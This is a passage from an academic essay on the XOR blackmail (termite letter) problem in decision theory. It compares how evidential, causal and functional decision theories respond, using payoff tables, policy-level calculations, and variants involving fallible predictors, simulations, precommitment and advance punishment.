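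If the predictor also foresees slips, the results reverse. An agent who has decided to pay would still see refusing as a sign of termites, so paying passes. An agent who has decided to refuse would still see paying as a sign of a sound house, so refusing fails. Yudkowsky and Soares's letter is about what the agent will actually do, and their predictor is infallible, so they are right that an EDT agent who follows the rule pays.

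However, this doesn't make the letter harder for EDT than Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that the tickle defence and ratification can produce a version of EDT that takes both boxes, but their predictor is right only 99% of the time. If he were infallible and foresaw slips, both defences would fail there too, because the payoffs and probabilities would be the same as the homeowner's. If a fallible blackmailer predicts only from traits the homeowner can observe in herself, she can already infer from her inclination to pay that her house is probably sound, so she has no reason to pay. The defences fail when the predictor knows more than the agent about what she will do, whether or not the problem uses the XOR rule.

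### A causal agent that pays

The same condition can make a supposedly causal agent pay. The example uses logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as the computation runs longer. These include statements about what a given program will do, so an agent that uses logical induction can estimate its own behaviour.

The agent faces a long series of similar problems. Occasionally it experiments, choosing its act by a process it can't predict. The evidential version of the agent values an act by conditioning on taking it. The causal version values an act by conditioning on taking it *as an experiment*. This is meant to work like a randomized trial. If chance picked the act, any difference in results should be an effect of the act.

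In the blackmail problem for this agent, a disaster has a 1% chance of happening. A researcher who can predict both the disaster and the agent uses the XOR rule to decide whether to send a letter asking for half of what the disaster would cost. When the agent has experimented after receiving a letter, a disaster has happened every time it refused and never when it paid. The causal agent learns that paying costs half as much as refusing, so it pays.

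In effect, the agent treats the disaster as a result of its act. More generally, agents of this kind treat anything that would give them information about their next act as something the act influences. They can hardly avoid this, because they learn about causes by experimenting, the researcher has foreseen every experiment, and even a randomized trial can't show what causes what if the predictor can foresee it.

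This agent arguably has the wrong causal graph and so isn't a proper test of CDT. A CDT agent who has read the story knows that the researcher didn't cause the disaster. But she couldn't learn this by experimenting only in rounds where a letter came. She would also have to count the rounds without a letter, which would show her that disasters happen 1% of the time overall however she responds to letters.

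Surprisingly, the evidential version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent. Such a predictor can't foresee the agent's experiments any better than the agent can. The agent already knows its own policy, so its act gives it no further information about the forecast. Against a perfect predictor, both the evidential and causal versions take one box and pay the blackmailer. So for agents that learn in this way, the predictor's accuracy matters more than whether they are evidential or causal.

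The causal agent can also refuse for a very bad reason. Suppose that whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do next, it experiments by doing the opposite, and that disasters are much rarer than these experiments. If it often paid, most letters would arrive because it was going to pay, so a letter would make it nearly certain that it would pay. That certainty would trigger an experiment, so the agent ends up refusing most of the time.

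### Replies on behalf of EDT

An evidentialist can accept that one should pay. Among people who hold a letter from an infallible predictor, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. This is the argument for taking one box, with the same sums and probabilities. If an act matters only for what it indicates, the two cases are alike, and someone who takes one box because one-boxers get rich should pay for the same reason.

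The argument succeeds as a challenge to that kind of one-boxer, but it doesn't show that paying is rational. Anyone who finds it obvious that the homeowner should refuse can reject the argument's conclusion and infer that something besides evidence matters. CDT and FDT give different accounts of what that is.

The argument also depends on comparing only people who hold letters. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells argues that comparing the wealth of two groups shows which chose better only if both had the same opportunities. Suppose an observer fills the opaque box only for people with blue eyes, and blue-eyed people happen to take one box. They end up richer than green-eyed people who take both, but only because they had better boxes. Wells thinks the same is true of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

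Payers and refusers who receive the letter don't have equal opportunities either, because the predictor writes only to payers with sound houses and refusers with termites. Payers and refusers among all homeowners do have equal opportunities, since termites are equally common in both groups, and there the payers are poorer by the amount they have sent the predictor.

Wells offers a case of his own in which the opportunities are equal and EDT agents still do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and the agent can take the box free or buy it for $3,000. Buying seems absurd. But a predictor has also forecast whether she will buy, and he controls a light:

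- if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it free, he turns the light on;
- if it holds the invoice and he expects her to buy, he turns the light off;
- otherwise he tosses another coin to decide.

Like the letter, the light depends on both the forecast and a fact the predictor didn't influence. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the agent buys the box, it must hold the cheque, and she gains $3,000. If she takes it free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the invoice, and her expected gain is $2,667. If the light is off, she has an expected loss of $3,667 if she buys the box and a certain loss of $4,000 if she takes it free. An EDT agent would therefore buy the box whether the light was on or off.

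Wells also lets the agent pay $2,000 to choose without seeing the light. An EDT agent who knows how she would react pays this fee and then takes the box for free, so she loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both agents the same chances, so an evidentialist can't say that the predictor favored the other side, as a two-boxer can in Newcomb's problem. This seems the most serious objection to the simple evidentialist reply, because it uses the evidentialists' own standard of who ends up richer.

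### Managing the news

David Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news" and of calling the ostrich rational. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Arif Ahmed replies that the charge can mean several things, and he would reserve it for theories that tell people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend such pills, since taking one is no evidence that things are going well. A homeowner who pays an infallible predictor isn't deceiving herself either, because her new belief that she has no termites is true.

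Isaacs and Levinstein accept that EDT doesn't recommend the pill but think it manages the news in another way that is still irrational. To show this, they prefer the case of the prisoner and the warning light, which they call Torture, over Newcomb's problem, because FDT agents also take one box, for reasons unrelated to good news.

In Torture, captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). He first spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes. If the coin landed heads, the light is green 90% of the time and red 10%. If it landed tails, the percentages are reversed. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is also red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John now sees a red light, and he is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees one.

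If he doesn't pay, the chance of torture is 90%. If he does, the two flashes are either red and red, and the chance is still 90%, or green and red, which cancel out and make the chance 50%. He can't tell which round he is in, so his overall estimate lies between the two. It is about 87% if he weighs each possible situation by its probability and counts each red flash separately. Paying the dollar lowers his estimate by about three percentage points because it makes the warning light less informative, so an EDT agent who cares enough about avoiding torture pays.

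EDT agents will also pay to avoid seeing into box B before they choose in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein find that less damning because the payment stops the agent from later making a choice that she now disapproves of, whereas John has no such choice to prevent. There is a version with twins for anyone who objects to the memory loss.

Torture has weaknesses that the termite letter lacks. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratification requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they reject such requirements, partly because these sometimes forbid every available act. They also concede that their reasoning fails under the "Relevance Limiting Thesis", a disputed view about beliefs that concern one's own place in the world. On this view, all that John learns about the coin from seeing red now is that he sees red at least once. The chance of torture is then about 84% whether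 or not he pays, so he gains nothing by paying. The thesis also has the odd consequence that if each signal were a sequence of three flashes that always included both colours, John could learn nothing about the coin from watching them. Torture is the more natural case, but the termite letter is harder for an evidentialist to escape, provided that the predictor is good enough.

### Do the other theories do any better?

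Another reply is that attackers can target the followers of any decision theory. A commenter on a forum page for *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argues that blackmail is essentially a violent attack, and that attackers who hated causal decision theorists could make them poor too. The commenter adds that ransomware victims often pay and think they are better off for it.

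Yudkowsky and Soares grant that any theory loses to someone who punishes people for holding it. But the termite predictor doesn't care what theory the homeowner holds, only whether she will pay. The ransomware comparison doesn't support EDT either, since ransomware victims pay to get their files back, and the homeowner's payment doesn't affect whether she has termites.

A better version of the reply points to cases where CDT agents lose money without anyone singling them out. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT means accepting an expected loss, then extends it to a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. An agent therefore can't avoid exploitation just by switching from EDT to CDT, though this doesn't make paying the termite predictor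 any more sensible.

How badly the letter damages EDT also matters to people who are unsure which theory is right. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (Vallinder 2020) argues that an altruistic agent should follow EDT even if she thinks CDT considerably more likely to be true, because she should hedge towards whichever theory says more is at stake, as long as she finds both reasonably credible. Someone who thinks the letter refutes EDT could give it no credence, and would then have no reason to hedge. But one example is weak grounds for ruling out EDT entirely, especially when CDT has embarrassing examples too.

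### If the homeowner might be a simulation

One defence of EDT questions whether the homeowner knows that she is holding a real letter. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that if a predictor works by simulating people, a simulated person mustn't be able to tell that she is simulated. Otherwise she might behave differently, and the simulation would be useless. So anyone who faces such a predictor should allow that she may be the simulated version. Treutlein says that this makes decision theories "more updateless", because the agent has to reason without knowing whether she is real or simulated.

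To see how this could help EDT, suppose that the predictor always runs one perfect simulation in which the homeowner reads the letter, and that both versions of her care only about the real homeowner's money. The chance of termites is again 10%. Some version of her reads a letter whether or not the house has termites. If she follows the Relevance Limiting Thesis, she learns nothing from reading it, and the chance of termites stays at 10% whichever act she considers. If she is a payer, the real homeowner gets a letter and loses $1,000 in the 90% of cases where the house has no termites. The expected value is therefore −$100,900 for paying and −$100,000 for refusing, so an EDT agent refuses.

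The result changes if she gives more weight to possibilities that contain more readers. A payer has two readers if her house is sound and one if it has termites, so her chance of termites falls to 5.3%. For a refuser it rises to 18.2%. Paying is then worth about −$53,600 and refusing about −$181,800, so she pays. The defence thus depends on the same disputed question about self-locating belief as Torture, and an EDT agent who accepts the Relevance Limiting Thesis avoids the problem in both examples. The defence also needs two assumptions that are not in the original story: that the predictor uses simulations she could mistake for her own life, and that the simulated version of her cares about the real one.

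The same uncertainty can change what a CDT agent does with Newcomb's boxes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if she might be the simulation, taking one box might cause the predictor to put the million in the real box, so she could take one box on causal grounds. With the termite letter, a simulated CDT agent who paid could only cause the predictor to send the real homeowner a letter and collect her $1,000, so she would still refuse. If she does take one box in Newcomb's problem, she chooses as an FDT agent does in both problems. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this generalises by looking for reasonable self-locating beliefs that would make CDT agree with the policy an agent would have chosen beforehand.

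## XOR blackmail as a choice of policy

The homeowner could also have decided, before any letter arrived, how she would respond to one. Cooper and colleagues call this the *ex ante* perspective, which asks what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, even if she never had the chance. From this perspective, she compares policies instead of acts.

Nate Soares sets out the possibilities in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent. There are four conceivable worlds: letter and termites (LT), no letter and termites (NT), letter and no termites (LN), and neither (NN). An infallible predictor who keeps to the XOR rule leaves two of them possible under each policy:

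| Policy | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | LN: she gets the letter and loses $1,000 | NT: she gets no letter and loses $1,000,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | NN: she gets no letter and loses nothing | LT: she gets the letter and loses $1,000,000 |

A homeowner who would pay gets the letter only if her house is sound, and one who would refuse gets it only if her house is infested. Her policy therefore determines in which case she gets the letter, but it has no effect on whether the house is infested.

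In the termite column, the two policies cost the same, because a payer with termites never gets a letter and so never pays. In the other column, paying costs $1,000 more. This differs from the payoff table of Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each column, and no rescaling can turn a difference into a tie. The corresponding policies also rank in the opposite order. Against an infallible predictor, a policy of taking one box earns $1,000,000 and a policy of taking both earns $1,000, but a policy of paying, which corresponds to taking one box, does worse than refusing. So the payoffs match only for someone who already has the letter and is choosing an act.

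### What each policy costs

Let *p* be the chance of termites, *D* the damage they do and *c* the sum the predictor demands. The average losses are:

Paying: *pD* + (1 − *p*)*c*

Refusing: *pD*

The policy of paying has an expected cost (1 − *p*)*c* higher than the policy of refusing. The expected damage is the same under both, so a homeowner choosing between them has no more reason to pay when the termites are more destructive.

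Soares's correspondent wanted to see the problem worked out in this way, with a stated chance of termites, to check that a change of strategy doesn't have to change that chance. Suppose there are 1,000 households of each type, and 10% of houses are infested:

| | 1,000 payers | 1,000 refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Infested houses | 100 | 100 |
| Letters received | 900, all at sound houses | 100, all at infested houses |
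| Termite damage | $100,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| Paid to the predictor | $900,000 | $0 |
| Total loss | $100,900,000 | $100,000,000 |

Among households with letters, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000. Among households without letters, every payer has termites and no refuser does. An EDT agent who is holding a letter compares only LN with LT. Someone choosing a policy compares the payer's outcomes (LN and NT) with the refuser's (LT and NN), weighting each outcome by its probability.

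Melas Kyriazi (2023), in *XOR Blackmail*, does the calculation both ways with smaller sums. The chance of termites is again 10%, the damage is 100 and the demand is 10. Before any letter, paying costs 19 on average and refusing costs 10. Given that the letter has come, paying costs 10, and by the same reasoning refusing costs 100. (The lecture has a fair coin choose the policy, which gives both policies a positive probability and so avoids EDT's trouble with acts that the agent is sure she won't perform.)

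With the termite letter, a policy of paying adds less than 1% to the average loss. Paying is much worse in the original stock-market version, where the scandal has a 0.4% chance of happening. An agent that refuses loses $600,000 on average, while an agent that pays loses $100.2 million, or 167 times as much. The later termite version has a smaller demand, which makes paying more tempting but also a much smaller mistake.

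What do the payers get for their $900,000? They get a different pattern of news. If a payer hears nothing from the predictor, she can infer that she has termites, while a refuser can infer the same from a letter. Either way 10% of households get bad news and 90% get good news. As Soares puts it, the question is whether the homeowner is willing to pay $1,000 to make sure that the letter shows up only where there are no termites. (The refuser at least gets her bad news in writing, free of charge.)

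Even this depends on the predictor following the XOR rule exactly. The *termite dilemma* entry words the rule more loosely, so that he promises only that what he writes is true. A predictor who wants money could then write only to payers with sound houses, and refusers would no longer learn anything from his silence. The average losses would stay the same.

### If the predictor makes mistakes

Let *q* again be the chance that the predictor is right, with the same assumptions as before. He will now sometimes miss a payer with a sound house and write to one with termites, so a payer's average loss is:

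*pD* + *c* × [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)]

The refuser still loses *pD*, because she ignores any letter that comes. With a 10% chance of termites and a demand of $1,000, the policy of paying compares as follows:

| Predictor's accuracy | Letters per 1,000 payers | Average extra cost of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 900 | $900 |
| 99% | 892 | $892 |
| 75% | 700 | $700 |
| 50% | 500 | $500 |
| 0% | 100 | $100 |

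Paying is never the better policy, however accurate the predictor is. The expression in square brackets is the probability that a payer gets a letter, which can't be negative. This also holds if the predictor makes more mistakes about refusers than about payers, or more mistakes when there are termites. The policies tie only if payers never get letters, for instance because the predictor is infallible and every house is infested.

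In XOR blackmail, refusing is the better policy however often the predictor errs, because the letter doesn't cause any harm. Under a selective threat, paying can be the better policy if the predictor too often threatens refusers by mistake.

Soares remarks that the problem still works if the predictor is right 99% of the time, and probably even at 51% if the termites are costly enough compared with the demand, in the sense that an EDT agent would still be tempted to pay. At 51%, with the usual sums and a 10% chance of termites, her chance of having termites after the letter is about 10.4% if she refuses and 9.6% if she pays. That difference is worth about $7,200 to her, so she pays the $1,000. If the predictor were wrong more often than right, paying after the letter would be evidence of termites, and she would refuse. Paying is a mistake at any accuracy, but accuracy affects whether she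 makes it and how much she loses on average.

### FDT's calculation, corrected

An FDT agent does something close to this even with the letter in her hand. She supposes that her procedure, given a letter, outputs "pay", and then that it outputs "refuse". Changing the output changes whether the predictor writes to her, but the chance of termites stays at *p*. *Cheating Death in Damascus* turns this into two equations, which with the dollar sums are:

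Pay: −$1,001,000 × *p* − $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

Refuse: −$1,000,000 × *p*

The first equation contains a slip. It charges the payer $1,000 in an infested house, where an infallible predictor wouldn't have sent her a letter. The paper starts with the four combinations of letter and termites, but then lets the payoff depend only on whether there are termites and whether she pays, as if she paid in every case. However, the output she is varying is her response to a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares handle this correctly in their own discussion of the letter, where an agent who gets no letter is running her procedure on a different input. The corrected value of paying is:

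−$1,000,000 × *p* − $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

Soares describes this version in words in the exchange with his correspondent. If *p* is 0.1, paying is worth −$100,900 instead of −$101,000, and refusing is still worth −$100,000, so the advantage of refusing falls from $1,000 to $900. Refusing is still better for any *p* below 1, but the paper's claim that it "dominates" becomes weaker because the two policies now tie when there are termites. The correction also fits better with the paper's conclusion that paying only amounts to "changing the conditions under which the letter is sent".

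FDT's verdict depends on leaving the letter out of the probabilities. Suppose the agent first set her output to "pay" and then conditioned on having received a letter. An infallible predictor writes to payers only if their houses are sound, so she would infer that she had no termites. If she set her output to "refuse" instead, she would infer that she had them. Like the EDT agent, she would then compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pay. Intervening on the decision procedure is therefore not enough to make an agent refuse. She must also use the same chance of termites for each output she considers. She can do this by leaving the letter out, or by updating on it before she varies her output and then holding the new chance fixed, which is how the version of FDT that Isaacs and Levinstein describe would work.

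### Does the letter change which policy is best?

Soares's correspondent objects that although never paying is the best strategy at the start, paying is the best strategy for someone who is going to receive a letter. If the recipient pays, her house must not have termites, since otherwise the predictor would have been wrong. By paying, she therefore seems able to affect whether her house has termites.

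The first of Soares's two replies is that paying has no effect on termites, so an agent who pays is "basically just burning $1000", whatever she has learned. A CDT agent would say the same, and this is sufficient reason to refuse for anyone who thinks that only effects matter. It won't persuade an evidentialist, who never claimed that paying had any effect.

Soares's other reply concerns how the predictor decides whether to send the letter. When a homeowner's house is sound, he has to imagine her reading the letter there. If she would refuse to pay, the letter would be false, so he doesn't send it. Soares concludes that she should reason as if she didn't yet know whether her situation was consistent. She should be ready to refuse in a sound house, even though her readiness means she will never get a letter in one. In his words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've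 worked". Ben Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game theory, where players work out what they would do even at late stages that rational players would never reach.

This explains why refusers with sound houses don't get the letter. But it is little comfort to a refuser who has received one from an infallible predictor. She is in LT, and she now knows she isn't in the world where her policy saved her $1,000. She can accept everything Soares says about how the letter came to be sent and still wonder why that other world should count.

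The correspondent makes a similar complaint about FDT in general. It may be best *ex ante*, but someone who cares about her own life from here on should update on the news and then follow CDT. That would be a serious objection in many dilemmas, but it gives the homeowner no reason to pay, because CDT also tells her to refuse once the letter has come. She can reject the policy verdict only if she thinks the evidential comparison between LN and LT is the one that matters.

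### An evidentialist who can commit beforehand

Before the letter arrives, even an evidentialist would bind herself to refuse if she could. Suppose that being a payer or a refuser is no evidence about termites (payers don't, for instance, take better care of their timber). The chance of termites is then 10% conditional on either policy, so she expects to lose $100,900 if she binds herself to pay and $100,000 if she binds herself to refuse.

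If the agent foresees that she would otherwise pay, she should be willing to give up to $900 to bind herself to refusing. With a 99% accurate predictor who takes this commitment into account, the commitment is worth $892. In the stock-market version, it is worth up to $99.6 million, because the agent has a 99.6% chance of receiving a demand for $100 million.

She doesn't have to commit before the predictor acts. Suppose he has already decided whether to write, and his infallible forecast covered her commitment too. As long as she has no idea whether there is a letter, binding herself to refuse still leaves the chance of termites at 10%, so it is still worth $900 to her. Her attitude changes only when she learns that the letter exists.

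For a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, the time of the prediction matters. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who works from the agent's DNA at birth. At any later time, CDT advises her to commit to taking both boxes, because her commitment can no longer affect the prediction. With the termite letter, a commitment to refuse can't make a CDT agent worse off no matter when she makes it, and she would refuse even without one.

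The evidentialist could also protect herself by paying someone to destroy her post unread. That would be worth the same $900, since she can't respond to a demand she never sees. In Isaacs and Levinstein's variant of Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent similarly pays not to see into box B. She would rather bind herself to take one box and keep her money, but that option isn't available. An FDT homeowner would happily open her post, because followers of FDT never give information a negative value. Yudkowsky and Soares count this in the theory's favour.

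Now suppose the evidentialist has bound herself to refuse, at a cost of at most $900, and the letter arrives. If she found an unexpected way out of the commitment, she would pay up to $999,000 for it, because escaping and paying the predictor would be evidence that her house was sound.

Her change of plan is odd because she had planned for this very letter and has learned nothing that the plan didn't allow for. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call it time inconsistency when an agent plans an action for a certain observation, makes that observation, and then does something else. They attribute it to bad planning, because the agent has wrongly predicted her own behaviour. An evidentialist can avoid the inconsistency by admitting from the start that she will pay, but she still loses $900 on average.

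EDT can evaluate policies instead of acts and still tell the homeowner to pay. Everitt and colleagues define an act version and a policy version of EDT for an agent who makes a series of choices. The first treats only the next action as evidence about what will happen next, and the second uses the agent's whole future policy. Both also condition on everything the agent has observed so far, and they coincide when she has only one decision left. So once the homeowner has read the letter, both versions tell her to pay. To refuse, she would have to evaluate her policy using only what she knew before the letter came.

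Some people sympathetic to EDT are willing to make that change. *Can you control the past?* suggests that an attractive version of EDT probably requires something like following the policy you would have wanted to commit to from a standpoint that "forgets" some of what you now know. Cohesive Decision Theory, which Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, has a similar rule. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain it, the rule is roughly that an agent should act as she would have chosen to commit herself at the start of her life, before anyone had predicted anything about her. Under both rules, the homeowner should refuse. How much she forgets doesn't matter, as long as she isn't left certain of termites, because refusing is the better policy at any other starting probability of termites.

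The drawback is that she ignores evidence she has, which is awkward for an evidentialist. *Can you control the past?* says the most immediate objection to such rules is that they will choose a payoff the agent knows for certain to be lower. Whether refusing the letter is an example depends on how we compare the payoffs. Refusing loses her $999,000 if we compare LN with LT, but saves her $1,000 if we hold the state of the house fixed.

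Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, warns against judging decision theories by results like the evidentialist's average loss of $900, because for almost any pair of theories we can find cases where one does better on average than the other. He gives a multi-stage case in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. But EDT has a further problem here, besides leaving the homeowner poorer than followers of a rival theory. Before the letter arrives, EDT itself ranks refusing above paying, and she would spend money to stop herself from following EDT once it arrives. Soares and Fallenstein call theories with this defect unstable, because an agent using such a theory would abandon it if she could rewrite her own decision procedure.

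CDT is unstable in the same sense, since its followers would willingly commit to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor makes his forecast, but would take both boxes afterward. The instability therefore can't show that CDT is the better theory overall. In XOR blackmail, though, only the evidentialist needs to commit in advance to keep herself from paying later.

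## Extortion by a predictor that harms those it expects to refuse

In XOR blackmail, refusing is the better policy because a homeowner's willingness to pay doesn't affect whether she gets termites. Suppose instead that it did. The house has no termites at first, and the predictor forecasts whether its owner will pay him $1,000 if asked. If he expects her to refuse, he releases termites that will do $1,000,000 of damage. If he expects her to pay, he leaves the house alone. He then writes to her, explains the rule he followed, and asks for the money. She can't inspect the house before she answers, and he will do nothing more whatever she decides.

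This is advance punishment in its simplest form. Her possible losses are:

| | He expected her to pay (no termites) | He expected her to refuse (termites) |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −$1,000 | −$1,001,000 |
| She refuses | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

Anyone who receives the XOR letter faces the same four payoffs as in advance punishment. Adding $1,001,000 to each gives the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. But advance punishment shares more than payoffs with Newcomb's problem, and is the same problem with the prizes restated as losses. A prediction of the homeowner's choice determines whether she keeps the million, and every homeowner gets to choose, whereas the XOR blackmailer writes only to some.

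### When paying is the better policy

Let *q* again be the chance that the predictor is right, *c* the demand and *D* the damage. A payer always loses *c*, and she also suffers the damage if he mistakes her for a refuser. A refuser suffers the damage whenever he gets her right. The average losses are:

Paying: *c* + (1 − *q*)*D*

Refusing: *qD*

Paying is cheaper when *q* is greater than (1 + *c*/*D*)/2, which is 50.05% with these sums. Lewis's threshold for Newcomb's problem is the same number, for the same reason. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, payers lose $11,000 on average and refusers lose $990,000. In XOR blackmail, no level of accuracy makes paying the better policy.

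An EDT agent who has received the demand calculates the same two figures and pays. Everybody receives a demand, so she learns nothing from getting one and has no reason to change the policy she would have chosen beforehand. A CDT agent refuses, because paying won't remove any termites. But before the forecast, she would spend up to $979,000 to bind herself to pay. In XOR blackmail, it was the EDT agent who wanted to bind herself, and she wanted to bind herself to refuse.

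An FDT agent pays because, when she supposes that her procedure outputs "refuse", she also supposes that the predictor forecasts this and damages the house. In XOR blackmail the forecast also depends on her procedure's output, but it affects only whether she gets a letter.

| | XOR letter | Advance punishment |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Pays |
| CDT | Refuses | Refuses |
| FDT | Refuses | Pays |
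| Better policy | Refuse | Pay |

FDT reaches different verdicts in the two dilemmas, so they differ in subjunctive dependence. For an EDT agent who has received the letter, the dilemmas are identical if the predictor is infallible or if the XOR homeowner's prior probability of termites was 50%.

### Published predictors that punish

The closest published case is in a short play. Elga (2019), in *Newcomb University*, has a Professor Evidentia point a stun gun at a visitor, Ms. Neutra, and explain that she is about to shock her for her own good. A device on the ceiling forecast last week whether Evidentia would do this. If it expected her to go ahead, it left Neutra alone. If it expected her to hold back, it gave Neutra twenty shocks, each as painful as the one from the gun. Neutra's total is then:

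| | Device expected a shock | Device expected no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentia shocks her today | 1 | 21 |
| Evidentia holds back | 0 | 20 |

One shock corresponds to the $1,000 and twenty to the termites. Because the small loss is a twentieth of the large one, shocking Neutra is the better policy only if the device is right more than 52.5% of the time. The case isn't quite extortion, because nobody collects the shock as a payment. The person choosing is also not the person who suffers, and Neutra remembers whether anything happened to her last week.

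Elga compares this with the case of Professor Causey, who keeps putting his finger into special electrical outlets. A scanner in each outlet predicts whether he will touch it. If it predicts that he will, the outlet shocks him when he touches it, and shocks him slightly worse from a distance when he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't, the outlet never shocks him, and it plays a pleasant melody if he touches it. Touching is better whichever prediction was made, so Causey, a causal decision theorist, touches every outlet and always gets a shock. The children and cats who wander through the building mostly leave the outlets alone and are not harmed.

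Neutra thinks both professors are mad. Elga replies in a note that, apart from "inessential window dressing", the two professors face the same choice, so a theory on which one chooses wrongly should imply that the other chooses rightly. Elga guesses that the setting misleads readers, who half suspect that the outlet is ordinary. If it were, leaving it alone would be the right choice under both theories. The same caution applies to the termite case, since many people find it natural to leave $1,000 behind on a game show but repugnant to hand it to a man who infests houses, even when the sums and forecasts are identical.

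Paying to avoid a predictor's harm is worthwhile only if the harm depends on refusal in particular. In the Death in Damascus dilemma, as Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, a man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow, guided by an infallible forecast of where he will be. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to him and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, the same amounts the homeowner faces. But Death will be in Aleppo if he flees and in Damascus if he stays, so fleeing would waste the $1,000.

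A CDT agent who ends up with termites can defend her choice by pointing out that, by the time she made it, no option would have saved the house. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their single-choice case to rule out this defence. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she expected him not to buy, and her forecasts are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys holds money only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average. Yet at least one box always holds $3, so a CDT buyer must think that one of them has at least an even chance of holding it. That makes the box worth at least $1.50 to him, and he buys it. The seller's offer is a stronger objection to CDT than advance punishment is, because the buyer could have avoided any loss by declining, whereas the homeowner's house was already infested when she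 chose.

### Giving the blackmailer some power to harm

XOR blackmail and advance punishment differ in where the termites come from. The following case, which is not from the literature, gradually changes that source and keeps everything else the same.

Termites arrive naturally with probability *p*, as in XOR blackmail. An infallible predictor then forecasts how the homeowner would respond to his letter. If the house is sound and he expects her to refuse, he infests it with probability *h*. Finally, he applies the XOR rule to the current state of the house to decide whether to send the letter. When *h* is zero, this is ordinary XOR blackmail. When *h* is 1 and there are no natural termites, it is advance punishment, because every payer has a sound house, every refuser has an infested one, and all of them get letters.

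The average losses are:

Paying: *pD* + (1 − *p*)*c*

Refusing: *pD* + (1 − *p*)*hD*

Where termites would have come anyway, both policies cost *D*. In the remaining houses, a payer loses *c* for certain and a refuser runs a risk *h* of losing *D*. So paying becomes the better policy when *h* exceeds *c*/*D*, which is 0.1%, whatever the natural chance of termites. With a natural chance of 10%, the figures are:

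| Chance *h* that he infests a refuser's sound house | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Share of refusers' letters that follow his own sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,900 | $100,000 | 0% |
| 0.05% | $100,900 | $100,450 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | $100,900 | $100,900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | $100,900 | $109,000 | 8% |
| 10% | $100,900 | $190,000 | 47% |
| 100% | $100,900 | $1,000,000 | 90% |

At the value of *h* where paying becomes the better policy, more than 99% of the refusers who get letters have termites that the predictor did not cause. This threshold is low because the demand is small compared with the damage. With the sums from the original stock-market version, a $100 million demand and $150 million in damage, the predictor would have to sabotage two-thirds of the refusers he was able to before paying became the better policy. Whenever *h* is above zero, the comparison of policies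 depends on the size of the damage, unlike in XOR blackmail.

At every value of *h* in the table, someone holding the letter has a sound house if she pays and termites if she refuses. The four payoffs don't change either. An EDT agent therefore always pays, and a CDT agent always refuses. An FDT agent refuses when *h* is below 0.1% and pays when it is above. EDT's advice matches the better policy once the predictor is dangerous enough, and CDT's matches it while he is nearly harmless, but neither theory's advice depends on how dangerous he is.

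If the predictor makes mistakes, the probabilities do shift with *h*, but very little near the threshold above which paying is the better policy. If he is right 99% of the time and always acts on his forecast, that threshold is about 0.101%. As *h* rises from zero to the threshold, a letter-holder's chance of having termites if she refuses increases from 91.67% to 91.74%. The threshold is higher for less accurate predictors, at about 0.16% for 75% accuracy and 2.9% for 51%.

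### What a payoff matrix leaves out

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* recommends writing decision problems as structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and of some independent chance factor. The paper regards a causal diagram without such equations as only an aid to intuition. For the termites, the equations could be:

Forecast := her response, if she were to read the letter

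Termites := Natural, or (Sabotage and Forecast = refuse and not Natural)

Letter := Termites XOR (Forecast = pay)

Loss := *D* if Termites, plus *c* if she pays

"Natural" is true with probability *p* and "Sabotage" with probability *h*. The payoff matrix comes entirely from the last line, and *h* enters only through the second, so the same matrix can describe a harmless swindler or one who sabotages houses. If the predictor is infallible, the conditional probabilities are also the same in both cases, so adding them to the description doesn't help. The equation for the termites is needed to work out which policy is better.

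*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) makes the related argument that the usual story of Newcomb's problem doesn't fully specify the Bayes net, the graph that shows which variables' probabilities depend on which others. On this view, the arguments for one box and for two boxes assume incompatible nets, so the paradox is only a lack of precision. *When to take one box, when to take two* objects that one of the two readings makes the forecast statistically independent of the choice, which removes the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. A forecast can depend on the choice statistically without depending on it causally. This objection seems right. The equations above fully specify the termite case, and EDT and CDT still disagree about whether to pay. A fuller description can show that two dilemmas are different, but it won't settle which theory is correct.

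### If the harm has already happened

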